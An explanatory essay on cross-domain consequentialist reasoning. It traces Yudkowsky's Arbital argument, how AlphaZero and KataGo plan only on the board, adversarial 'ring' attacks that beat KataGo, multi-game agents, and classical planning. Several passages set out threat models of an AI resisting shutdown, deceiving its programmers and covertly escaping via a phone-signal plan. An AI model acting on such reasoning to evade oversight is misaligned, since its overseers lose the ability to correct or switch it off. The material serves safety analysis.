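# Cross-domain consequentialist reasoning: why narrow AI lacks it and how far current models have it

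## The argument and its terms

Cross-domain consequentialist reasoning means choosing actions for their predicted results when the chain of causes from action to result runs through several fields of knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the ability in the mid-2010s on Arbital, a wiki about mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). In *Advanced agent properties*, he compared the AI of the time to bees and beavers. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can study the other's work and design a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. Similarly, he argued, chess and Go programs played their games well but could not connect that skill to anything else.

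LessWrong's *General intelligence*, a companion text, describes how a human can look at the hive and the dam and imagine a gigantic dam with honeycomb reinforcement inside. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, yet they learn a far wider range of subjects. Yudkowsky supposes, for the sake of argument, that some set of factors in the human brain adds up to one central capacity for learning things that evolution never built in as instincts. Critics dispute that such a single capacity exists.

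### Choosing actions for their results

"Consequentialist" here describes a way of thinking, not the moral theory that judges acts right or wrong by their results. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines consequentialist reasoning as doing X because one predicts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. For example, a traveller who doesn't particularly like airports goes to one to be in Oxford the next day.

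A summary attached to the same Arbital text lists four requirements. The reasoner must be able to predict the outcomes of different actions, rank those outcomes, search for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high, and output the actions it finds. Yudkowsky's stock example is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. To conclude that this AI would improve its own intelligence if it could, one has to assume that it can predict what happens with and without the improvement, that it predicts more paperclips with the improvement, that it prefers more paperclips, and that it therefore chooses to improve itself.

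In symbols, the reasoner looks for an action X that maximises P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y given X. When forecasts are uncertain, a ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose an action. Someone who prefers two litres of milk to one, and one to none, cannot tell from that ranking whether to take one litre for certain or toss a coin for two litres or nothing. The choice depends on how much better each outcome is, so a coherent reasoner needs a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. The reasoner then picks the X with the largest sum of P(Y | X) × U(Y) over all possible outcomes Y.

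A reasoner can carry out the search in several ways. In backward chaining, it starts from the desired result, works out what would bring that about, and repeats the step for each answer until it reaches something it can do now. Other methods work forward. A chess program that examines its own moves, the opponent's replies and its replies to those fully meets the definition of a consequentialist, because it picks a move for the position it predicts will follow, but it considers only consequences on the board.

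Some systems behave as if they chose actions for their future results, but make no forecasts. Yudkowsky calls them pseudoconsequentialist, and his main example is natural selection. It is a fair approximation to say that spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, although no mind predicted that they would. Over millions of years, DNA survived if it built organisms that reproduced, and the result resembles design. A program that has learned the video game Pong by reinforcement learning (training in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely) can also be pseudoconsequentialist. It may contain nothing that predicts what would happen if the paddle moved to a given spot, and may simply repeat what won before.

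A system that forecasts the results of its actions and one that acts from habit can be hard to tell apart until their surroundings change. When humans began using birth control, natural selection did not promptly adjust, and human genes still reflect ancestral conditions. The Pong player likewise depends on the game staying the same. Good results in a familiar setting are therefore weak evidence of forecasting, and a stronger test changes the setting so that the old habit no longer works.

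The distinction matters less to some of the safety argument than it might seem. Yudkowsky holds that pseudoconsequentialism can be enough to produce what he calls convergent instrumental strategies, which are steps that help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on or gathering resources. A system that earned more reward in training whenever it avoided interruption could learn the habit of avoiding it. However, habits form only from past experience, so they can't supply a plan that nobody has ever tried.

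### Domains, narrow and general

Arbital's *Real-world domain* defines a domain as a class of problems at which one can aim an AI program, such as recognising faces, playing chess or driving a car. Each domain has its own set of options. A Go program wins by outputting good Go moves, and a self-driving car gets to its destination by turning, accelerating and braking.

Yudkowsky calls the domain that contains all others the "real-world domain". In it, a chess player might win by pulling faces to distract the opponent. He distinguishes it from merely realistic domains, such as driving. A robot driver may face wandering deer, burst tyres, imperfect sensors and a lack of time to think, but it responds only through the steering, accelerator and brakes. If it instead set up a hedge fund and hired a human chauffeur with the profits, it would be acting in the real-world domain. To do that, it would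 have to consider a wider range of options, which more driving skill would not give it.

A narrow AI is a system that works in one domain or a fixed few. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 definition appears in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, had in mind systems that perform a specific function at human level or better, so the term does not imply poor performance. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play checkers.

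Yudkowsky sees generality as above all a capacity to learn. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a later text from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, likewise proposes judging generality by how much a system learns rather than by how much it already knows. Humans learned to build moon rockets, although they are not born able to and their ancestors never needed to. By this measure, the programs that learned dozens of Atari video games in the 2010s were less narrow than Deep Blue, because one learning method could pick up many games with little setup. Yudkowsky still counted them as narrow because every game offered the same few joystick moves and nothing the programs learned concerned the world outside the screen.

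### A chain through several domains

Cross-domain consequentialism combines the two ideas. The reasoner wants Z and works out that Y would cause Z, that X would cause Y, and that W, which it can do, would cause X. In Yudkowsky's description, the four events lie in different domains, and understanding each one takes a different body of knowledge.

His everyday example connects a chess move to buying milk. The move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the tournament pays prize money, and the money rents a car to drive to the supermarket. Backward chaining starts with the milk and works back to the move. Getting milk requires a trip to the supermarket, the trip requires a car, renting the car requires money, and winning the tournament would provide it, so the next step is to move a bishop. A chess program can find the bishop move, probably a better one than any human could find, but it has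 no representation of the prize and so cannot make the move for the sake of the prize. The plan is an impractical way to buy milk, and the example is meant only to show that people routinely follow causes from one field into another.

The other illustration, in *Advanced agent properties*, is the one that made the argument a matter of safety. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gets out of its computer by making its memory hardware imitate a phone signal, in order to reach the internet secretly and gain computing power. He offers no method. His interest is in how much the AI would need to grasp before the idea could occur to it:

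- that its own use of memory bears some relation to a kind of radio signal
- that there are phones in the world outside the computer
- that those phones connect to the internet
- that the internet leads to other computers, whose capacity would be useful to it
- that running on more computers would make it more capable
- that the internet also contains others who would try to stop it if they noticed.

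These facts come from electronics, radio, consumer technology, networking, AI and security, and the plan fails if any one of them is missing. A radio expert who had never heard of the internet would see no reason to send the signal, and a network engineer who thought memory chips gave off no radio signals would see no way to send it. Security differs from the other fields because it constrains every step rather than supplying one. Each step has to escape the notice of people watching for it, and a planner can only arrange that if it can predict what they would see.

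Yudkowsky argues that narrow AI systems cannot learn about memory chips, phones and internet security, and that they also cannot relate those subjects to one another and reason strategically across them. These failings are separate, because a system might answer questions correctly on each subject and never combine them. He concludes that the ability "probably requires generality", which leaves open that some system might acquire it without generality.

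### Why the off-switch marks the threshold

Yudkowsky grouped cross-domain consequentialism with other "advanced agent properties", his term for abilities that mean people have to take a machine's goals seriously. His worked example is the off-switch. He paired the ability with big-picture strategic awareness, which he defined on the Arbital page of that name. An AI has this awareness if it understands that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that its programmers are agents whose behaviour it can model, and that all of this is part of a complicated real world that affects its goals. Its programmers might teach it these facts, it might be general enough to learn them by itself, or it might be good enough at improving itself to become that general.

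Neither cross-domain nor consequentialist reasoning is sufficient alone. A chess program plans ahead, but it represents only the board, not its own power supply. A system that could describe its off-switch in detail but never chose actions for their results would have no use for that description. An AI with both abilities can infer that being switched off would make its goal less likely to come about, and that some of its available actions affect whether that happens. This inference doesn't require a fear of death or a wish to live, and it applies to almost any goal, including making paperclips. An early draft, preserved in an edit history on the Alignment Forum, includes the further requirement that the AI "connect the dots".

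Once an AI models its programmers as agents with beliefs, it can also reason about which beliefs would lead them to shut it down and how to keep them from forming those beliefs. Yudkowsky argues that the risk of deception arises at this point.

The plan with the phone signal is further off because it requires detailed technical knowledge. He thought an AI could gain a rough grasp of the big picture earlier, and that this could be enough to give it a motive for avoiding shutdown before it had any competent means of doing so. He therefore wanted the work on corrigibility (designing an AI so that it lets people correct it or switch it off) finished by the time this awareness began to emerge, and did not mean the threshold as a signal for society to start thinking about the problem.

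Yudkowsky doubted that the difficulty could be avoided simply by building AI that does not reason about consequences, because linking actions to results is a large part of what makes an advanced AI useful. An "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, stops looking safer once its owners ask it for a plan and carry the plan out themselves. An AI that imitates a human planner has to represent the planning internally. If someone forbids a capable planner's best strategy, it will tend to find the next best, which is often very similar.

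### What "current" meant

Yudkowsky wrote in the present tense, so the date matters. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates the Arbital material to around 2015 to 2017 and lists Soares and Paul Christiano among the other contributors. Of two neighbouring texts, Yudkowsky's *Standard agent properties* (2015) was last edited on 18 December 2015, and his *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is from 16 January 2017. A draft in the edit history of *Advanced agent properties* mentions moves by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that at first puzzled human champions. AlphaGo became public in January 2016 and the finished text no longer contains the passage, so the final wording is almost certainly from 2016 or later.

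The "current" systems were therefore game programs, Atari learners, and the machine learning systems of the years just before large language models. Yudkowsky judged that the algorithms of the time could not usefully represent the big picture even if someone tried to explain it to them. Researchers who wanted to study resistance to shutdown had trouble producing it without rigging the demonstration. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had begun to study whether reinforcement learners learn to avoid interruption, but most work on corrigibility remained theoretical.

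Arbital closed to new development in 2017, and its public content moved to LessWrong in early 2025, as *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* records. Somebody has since changed the opening of the comparison with the bee and the beaver from "Current, 'narrow' AIs" to "Narrow" AIs, which removes the claim about the present. A few paragraphs earlier, the LessWrong version still describes current machine learning algorithms as nowhere near resisting an off-switch.

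The edit separates two questions that the original wording combined. The first is why narrow systems lack cross-domain consequentialism. The answer depends on how such systems work, and for a chess program it is the same in 2026 as it was in 2016. The second is how far the ability extends in today's general-purpose models, which train on very broad data and take on tasks in many domains. Only tests of those models can settle that question. The argument about bees and beavers cannot settle it, because it assumed narrow systems.

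## Why a chess or Go program cannot plan beyond the board

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to play chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) at a superhuman level by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the program's exact inputs and outputs, so we can see where its planning stops. A neural network suggests moves for a position, a search tests them by looking ahead, and training uses the results to improve the network.

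### The board and the list of moves

AlphaZero's network receives a stack of grids, each the size of the board. For chess, twelve grids of 8 × 8 cells show where the pieces stand, one for each of the six types of piece on each side. Two more show whether the position has occurred before. The network receives these 14 grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it, which makes 112. Another seven grids give the side to move, the number of moves played, both players' castling rights and the number of moves without progress, because 50 of those make a draw. For Go, the network receives only 17 grids of 19 × 19 cells.

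The program's output is a fixed list of moves, each with a probability. For chess, Silver and colleagues combined the 64 squares a piece can start from with 73 ways of moving it, which gives 4,672 entries. Fifty-six of the 73 are moves in a straight line (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight are knight's moves, and nine promote a pawn to something other than a queen. Most of the 4,672 moves are illegal in any one position, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The list for Go has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing.

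Given a position s, the network f outputs (p, v) = f(s). The list p gives each move a probability P, which reflects how promising the move seems before the program looks ahead. The number v estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

### How the search picks a move

AlphaZero checks the network's suggestions with Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree that has the current position at its root and a branch for each move. It does so in many short passes, or simulations, and each one has three steps:

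1. Start at the current position and follow moves through the tree until a new position comes up.
2. Run the network on that position to get its move probabilities and its value v.
3. Carry v back along the path and update Q, the average value found so far, for every move on it.

The program has a complete copy of the rules, so it can work out the position after any move and recognise the end of a game. During training it ran 800 simulations for each move it played.

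At each position in the tree, the search has to decide which branch to follow. It takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of times the search has visited that move, N is the total number of visits to all moves from the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

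For example, suppose that c is 1.5 and that the search has made 100 visits, so that √N is 10.

| Move | Q | P | Visits (n) | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.3 | 60 | 4.5 / 61 = 0.07 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.4 | 25 | 6 / 26 = 0.23 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.3 | 15 | 4.5 / 16 = 0.28 | 0.68 |

The next simulation goes to B, although A has the better average. If the averages stayed the same, C would overtake B after seven more visits to B. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits, which at this point would still be A.

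This selectivity greatly reduces the number of positions the program has to search. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games.

Training starts from a network with random weights. The program plays both sides of a game and stores two things for each position: the share of visits that the search gave to each move (π) and the game's final result (z). It then adjusts the network to reduce

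(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part pulls the value estimate towards the real result, and the second pulls the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network suggests unaided, each round gives the network something better to imitate. The chess version went through 44 million games in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips, and overtook Stockfish after about four.

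### What cannot enter the plan

Every quantity in the selection rule refers to the game. P is the prior probability of a legal move, Q is an average of predicted results, and n and N count simulations. AlphaZero cannot plan around its off-switch because it has no input grid showing the state of the switch, no move that affects it, and no rule for what happens when somebody presses it. More computing power would not add any of these, since a longer search only explores more of the same tree.

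The program can plan for one kind of interruption. Silver and colleagues stopped chess and shogi games that ran past a set length and scored them as draws. One of the network's input grids records the number of moves played, so the network could learn that a long game was heading for a draw and play accordingly. No grid indicates a coming power cut, and a game that breaks off halfway provides no result to train on. This difference comes from what the programmers encoded, not from the program's skill at chess.

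A Go program also cannot take prizes into account. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a match by two games to one against KataGo, a Go program that trains and searches much as AlphaZero does. Shin had a handicap of two extra stones and received 250 million won and a car, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The match was a real counterpart to Yudkowsky's chain from a chess move to a rented car. Shin could choose a cautious opening for the sake of the money, and he said beforehand that he planned to avoid fights and secure territory. KataGo's search had only the board to work on, so the same position in a friendly game would have given it the same problem.

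### A general algorithm and narrow players

AlphaZero's makers called their algorithm general, and it was general in the sense that it used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. Only the amount of random noise, which made the program try unusual moves, differed between games. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review of DeepMind's game programs, accordingly describes AlphaZero as more versatile than its Go-playing predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

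However, it is the method that is versatile. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and a copy that had learned shogi could not play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. A chess network's input cannot represent a 19 × 19 board, and its list of moves does not include placing a Go stone. To apply the method to another game, people had to encode that game and start the training again.

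DeepMind's 2015 Atari system, the deep Q-network, learned from the pixels on the screen and the score, so nobody had to encode the rules of each game. The same design learned 49 games, but the researchers trained a separate network for each, so training one network on Breakout did not help another play Space Invaders.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, tests whether AlphaZero stayed on the board only because its programmers gave it the board's rules, since MuZero's search had no copy of them. Instead, MuZero learned three functions. The first turns observations into an internal state, the second predicts the next state and reward after an action, and the third gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search ran inside this learned model. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and also did very well on Atari games.

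Yet each trained MuZero agent was also limited to its own game. It learned its model from that game's observations and actions, and training pushed the model to predict only what mattered for rewards, values and moves. Learning the dynamics removed the need for hand-written rules, but the model still covered only the game. Such an agent could represent a prize or a power supply only if these appeared in its observations and affected its reward.

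### Gaps in what KataGo has learned

Even on the board, a program can win almost every game without having learned concepts that its play seems to require. The clearest evidence comes from attacks on KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies, and learned only from its own side of the games.

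The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack against the protected version and found a more serious weakness. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, which is captured and removed from the board when no empty points remain next to it. The second adversary led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

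Human amateurs could beat the adversary, and its trick was simple enough for a person to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in the forum discussion *Ars Technica article about go*, suggested that the network has learned something like walking along a group in every direction and adding up its liberties until each path ends. On a ring the path never ends, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and the group looks much safer than it is. Wu estimates that this faulty method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of positions from ordinary games, so self-play puts little pressure on the network to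 learn a better one.

Wu began adding ring-shaped positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but a retrained one won again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

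| Program attacked | Attack | Simulations per move | Games the attacker won | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | new ring | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
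| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | final adversary of the series, ring | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | fresh adversary, ring | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | fresh adversary, ring | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | new ring | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

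Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo reaches superhuman play at about 64 simulations per move, so the weakness persisted well above that threshold. The defences increased the computing power needed for attacks, and each stopped the adversary it trained against. They failed against adversaries that could adapt, some of which needed less than a tenth of the computing power of the program they beat. To a human, the rings differ only slightly, and the differences do not make the defence any harder.

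The transformer result rules out the explanation that the fault comes from a network built around small neighbourhoods. Self-play is a likelier cause. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, Wu wrote that rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, and that its skill in ordinary fights between large groups does not carry over well enough to rings. So the program can fail to transfer a skill even between two kinds of position in the same game.

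This result also qualifies a claim in Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Consequentialist cognition*, that as a chess program becomes strongly superhuman, no description of its style predicts its moves better than the fact that they will win. The claim fits KataGo's ordinary play. Around a ring of stones, however, KataGo's counting error predicts its moves better than the assumption that it will win. A system can choose actions for their predicted results and still make badly wrong predictions in situations that were rare in its training.

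The flaw these attacks exploit is separate from KataGo's inability to plan for a prize, since a Go program without the flaw would be just as confined to the board. Longer searches reduced the adversaries' success, because the search applies the true rules of Go and can eventually find the capture that the network misjudged. According to *Beyond the Board*, the attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as much. Searching longer would not help KataGo foresee a power cut, because the rules of Go do not include one.

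### Training one agent on many games

If one game is too narrow, an obvious remedy is to train a single agent on many. DeepMind tried this with XLand, a simulated world whose games are generated by a program. By 2021 its agents had trained on about 3.4 million tasks, drawn from some 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes. Without further training, they could make progress in almost all of the games the researchers had kept out of training, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

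This was real generalisation, and neither AlphaZero nor the Atari learner had anything like it. But all the games shared the same physics, kinds of object and small set of actions, and their goals were relations between objects, such as holding a cube or standing near a sphere. An XLand agent could play a new game every time without ever encountering money, electricity or a person with a reason to stop it.

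DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, covered much more varied tasks. One network with a single set of weights learned 604 of them, including playing Atari games, captioning images, holding simple conversations and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It learned mostly by imitating recordings of specialist agents, and on more than 450 of the tasks it scored at least half as well as the expert. Its training helped unevenly on unseen tasks. It usually needed further training on examples of the new task, and for the Atari game Boxing its earlier training gave no advantage over starting from scratch.

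A single system can work in many domains without using actions in one to achieve goals in another. Gato, for example, was trained both to caption images and to move blocks with a robot arm, but none of its training tasks involved writing a caption as a step towards moving a block. Cross-domain consequentialism requires that kind of link, and training on more separate tasks does not by itself create it.

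DeepMind moved to commercial video games with SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent). The first version followed hundreds of simple instructions in everyday language, such as to go to a campfire, across a range of 3D games. It saw only the screen and acted only through a keyboard and mouse. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) acknowledged that the first version could handle only short, direct commands and often failed to generalise to new situations or instructions.

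SIMA 2 is built around a version of Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, trained further on a mixture of recorded gameplay and Gemini's original kinds of data. Without the original kinds of data, the model would have lost some of its ability to reason and converse. The gameplay came from three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Satisfactory and Valheim. The agent can work out several steps towards a broad goal and discuss them with the user. Its developers report that it comes much closer to human performance than the first SIMA across a range of games, and that it can carry out tasks in games it has never played.

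How strongly SIMA 2's results support generalisation depends on the game. The team measured performance in two games held out of training: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft, where it used 50 tasks with 15 starting conditions each. ASKA has new menus, graphics and mechanics, but it requires gathering, crafting and building, as the training games did. Minecraft is so common online that Gemini had already learned a good deal about it before SIMA 2 played it. The least familiar settings were photorealistic worlds that another model, Genie 3, generated on request, but the team assessed the agent there by observation and did not measure success rates.

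Judging by the team's account of the field, this breadth comes from pretrained models. Early agents that learned from scratch largely failed outside the settings they were trained in. Results improved as researchers added components that had already learned from images and text, and later built agents out of whole pretrained models. SIMA 2 gets its knowledge of what a campfire or an axe is for from Gemini, and training on gameplay mainly teaches it how to act on that knowledge with a keyboard and mouse.

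In 2026, KataGo is still a narrow program, strong enough that the best human player took a handicap against it. Agents that play many games, however, increasingly consist of a general-purpose model connected to game controls. SIMA 2 can press 96 keys and move a mouse, but its underlying model was also trained on text about computers, money and off-switches. AlphaZero cannot plan around such things because it has no representation of them, but that explanation does not apply to SIMA 2.

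## Finding a plan that passes through several domains

To turn facts about money, computers and off-switches into a plan, a model such as Gemini has to find a sequence of actions that leads to its goal among an enormous number that do not. The search gets much harder when the sequence can draw on several domains. Computer scientists have looked for ways to shorten this kind of search since the 1950s.

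### Working back from the goal

One of the first programs to use backward chaining was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw created in 1957. Its method, means-ends analysis, works like this:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick out a difference between them.
2. Find an action that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the action is possible now, take it and go back to step 1.
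4. If it isn't, make its preconditions (whatever has to be true before the action can happen) the new goal, and go back to step 1.

Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The school is some distance from home, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows that the parent needs one, so the parent's first action is to telephone the shop. The plan connects transport, electrical faults, shops and communication.

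GPS could not have worked out that plan by itself. It relied on a table of the actions that reduce each kind of difference, and people supplied the table for each task. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had applied GPS to eleven tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and integration in calculus, and each one needed its own description. Like AlphaZero, GPS used a general method but applied it to one narrow task at a time. To plan the telephone call, it would have needed a single table covering distance, flat batteries and what other people know.

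### What the search costs

Suppose a planner works in one domain, has 10 options at each step, and is 8 steps from its goal. There are 10⁸ possible plans, or 100 million. If the planner can act in any of four such domains at every step, it has 40 options per step and 40⁸ possible plans, or about 6.6 trillion. A computer that checked a million plans a second would finish the first search in 100 seconds and the second in about 76 days.

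Ten options is also very few for the real world, where many actions have parts that vary separately. There are about 8 billion strings of seven letters, and an e-mail is much longer. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) distinguishes between choosing from a small, fixed set of actions, where a planner can model each one, and inventing an action, where it cannot model every possibility. Yudkowsky considers backward chaining the simplest method of invention, and better than searching forward through every possible action.

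Backward chaining checks fewer chains than forward search only if each result has fewer plausible causes than each situation has possible actions. With three causes to consider at each of the 8 steps, the planner has 3⁸ = 6,561 chains to check, but with ten it is back to 100 million. Milk can come from a supermarket, a neighbour, a delivery service or a cow, so searching backward does not solve the problem by itself.

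Waypoints reduce the search much more. If the planner knows three evenly spaced states that the plan will pass through, the 8 steps become four pairs. Each pair has 10² possibilities, and the planner can solve one pair at a time, so the total is 4 × 10² = 400.

| Known waypoints | Plans to check, 10 options a step | Plans to check, 40 options a step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000,000 | about 6,600,000,000,000 |
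| One, halfway | 20,000 | 5,120,000 |
| Three, evenly spaced | 400 | 6,400 |

With three waypoints, opening all four domains costs 16 times as much as opening one. Without any, it costs 65,536 times as much.

These figures assume that the planner already has the right waypoints. If it instead had 100 candidates for each of the three waypoints and no way to tell which were right, trying every combination from scratch would mean checking up to 100³ × 400 = 4 × 10⁸ plans, four times as many as with no waypoints at all. Storing and reusing the result for each pair of steps would reduce this to about 30,000, but the planner would still need a source for the candidates.

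### Where the waypoints come from

In Arbital's chain from a chess move to a carton of milk, the natural waypoints are winning the tournament, having the prize money and having the car. They divide the plan into playing chess, collecting a prize, renting a car and going shopping, each of which requires knowledge of roughly one field.

A planner has to know more than one field to choose the waypoints, because each waypoint belongs to two. Winning the tournament is a chess result and also the condition for getting the prize money, which is in turn needed to get the car. Someone who knew only chess could list many possible waypoints, such as gaining control of the centre or drawing with a stronger opponent, but would have no reason to think that any of them led to milk. Four experts who each knew only one field could carry out the four parts of the plan, but they might never come up with it.

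Yudkowsky (2002) explains that waypoints, which he calls subgoals, make planning manageable because a planner that knows money leads to a car and a car leads to milk can look for ways to get money without going through the rest of the chain again. He adds that this shortcut is imperfect. The tournament might award a voucher for chess books, which can't buy a car. Or the final might last until the supermarket has closed, so that the planner gets the money too late to buy milk. Both errors depend on how two fields interact, so an expert in only one of them could miss the problem.

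Yudkowsky also points out that planning requires knowing what causes what, whereas prediction can use any correlation. For example, seeing someone with a trophy is a good reason to expect that they have prize money, but buying a trophy doesn't produce prize money.

Subgoals can interfere with each other even in a simple domain. In the 1970s the computer scientist Gerald Sussman described a puzzle with three toy blocks. Block C is on top of block A, with block B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that puts A on B first has to take A off again to get B onto C. If it starts by putting B on C, A is trapped underneath both. The solution is to interleave the two subgoals by moving C to the table, putting B on C, and then putting A on B.

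### The frame problem

A planner also has to work out what will still be true after each action. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969, while describing actions in formal logic, where every assumption must be stated. In their example, a person looks up a number in a telephone book and then makes a call. They could not prove that the call would work until they added the assumption that people who have a telephone still have it after looking up a number.

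With n actions and m facts that could change, a programmer may need n × m of these assumptions. Four domains with 25 actions and 250 facts each need at most 4 × 25 × 250 = 25,000 assumptions if they are described separately. A single description of all four may need 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. The additional 75,000 assumptions each concern an action in one domain and a fact in another.

STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971, avoided most of this work. Each action has lists of the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false, and the planner treats everything else as unchanged. In 1991 Raymond Reiter found a similarly compact way to do this in logic, and many researchers now regard the technical problem as largely solved.

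However, the solution works only if someone has listed the effects that matter. A programmer describing how a computer writes to memory would probably list only the change in the stored data. A planner using that list could not discover Yudkowsky's phone-signal plan, which relies on the radio waves the hardware gives off, a side effect in another domain.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in the 1980s that the frame problem was part of a much wider one. When people decide what to believe or do, any fact they know might turn out to matter, whatever field it comes from. For example, tree rings preserve a record of the sun's past activity, so a fact about trees can help settle a question about the sun. Fodor called this openness "isotropy". A planner with millions of facts can't check them all against every decision, but skipping the irrelevant ones seems to require identifying them first.

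Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a bomb. It pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off while this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, which sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, never acts because it keeps adding to its list of consequences to ignore.

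One reply to Fodor is that people don't solve this problem either. They use rules of thumb, consider a few facts that come to mind, and often overlook something important. A planner that did equally well would be useful, and potentially dangerous, even with no guarantee that it would find every relevant fact. Fodor answered that choosing the right rule of thumb for a situation also requires judging what is relevant.

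Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars offered a different reply in 2005, objecting to the picture of a central reasoner going through facts one by one. In their model, many specialised processes run at the same time, so no single process has to examine everything. Each responds to whatever it recognises, and they compete to have their results passed on to all the others.

Language models do something comparable. A mechanism called attention gives each earlier piece of a text a weight that determines how much it influences the processing of the current piece. Any fact in the text can affect any other, but only because the model compares nearly every piece with every other. In the standard design, a text of 100,000 pieces requires about 5 billion comparisons each time the mechanism runs. Knowledge from training works differently, because the model has no list of facts to go through. A question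 about renting a car brings up knowledge about driving licences and deposits because training has linked them.

Models routinely bring in relevant facts from distant fields, although nobody has written rules for which facts to consider. This counts against Fodor's pessimism about whether a computer could judge relevance. But it leaves his question mostly unanswered, because it provides no general account of what makes a fact relevant and no assurance that the model has found the facts that matter. The links models draw between fields also come largely from text by people who had already seen the connection, so they are least dependable for a plan that joins two fields in a way nobody has written about.

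### Chimpanzees and locked boxes

Chimpanzees, like humans, can follow a chain of means to an end. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, describes a 1970 experiment by the German researcher J. Döhl. Food lies in a locked transparent box, the key to that box lies in a second transparent box, and so on through five boxes. Another series of five leads to nothing. Chimpanzees are offered two keys, one for each series, and can learn to pick the one that eventually leads to the food.

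The experiment is good evidence that a chimpanzee can look several steps ahead before acting, since the first key resembles food no more than the other one does. It is less clear whether the animal works backwards. Yudkowsky calls it backward chaining, but the boxes are transparent and neither series branches, so following each key forward leads to the same choice. He also doesn't say how many animals there were or how often they succeeded.

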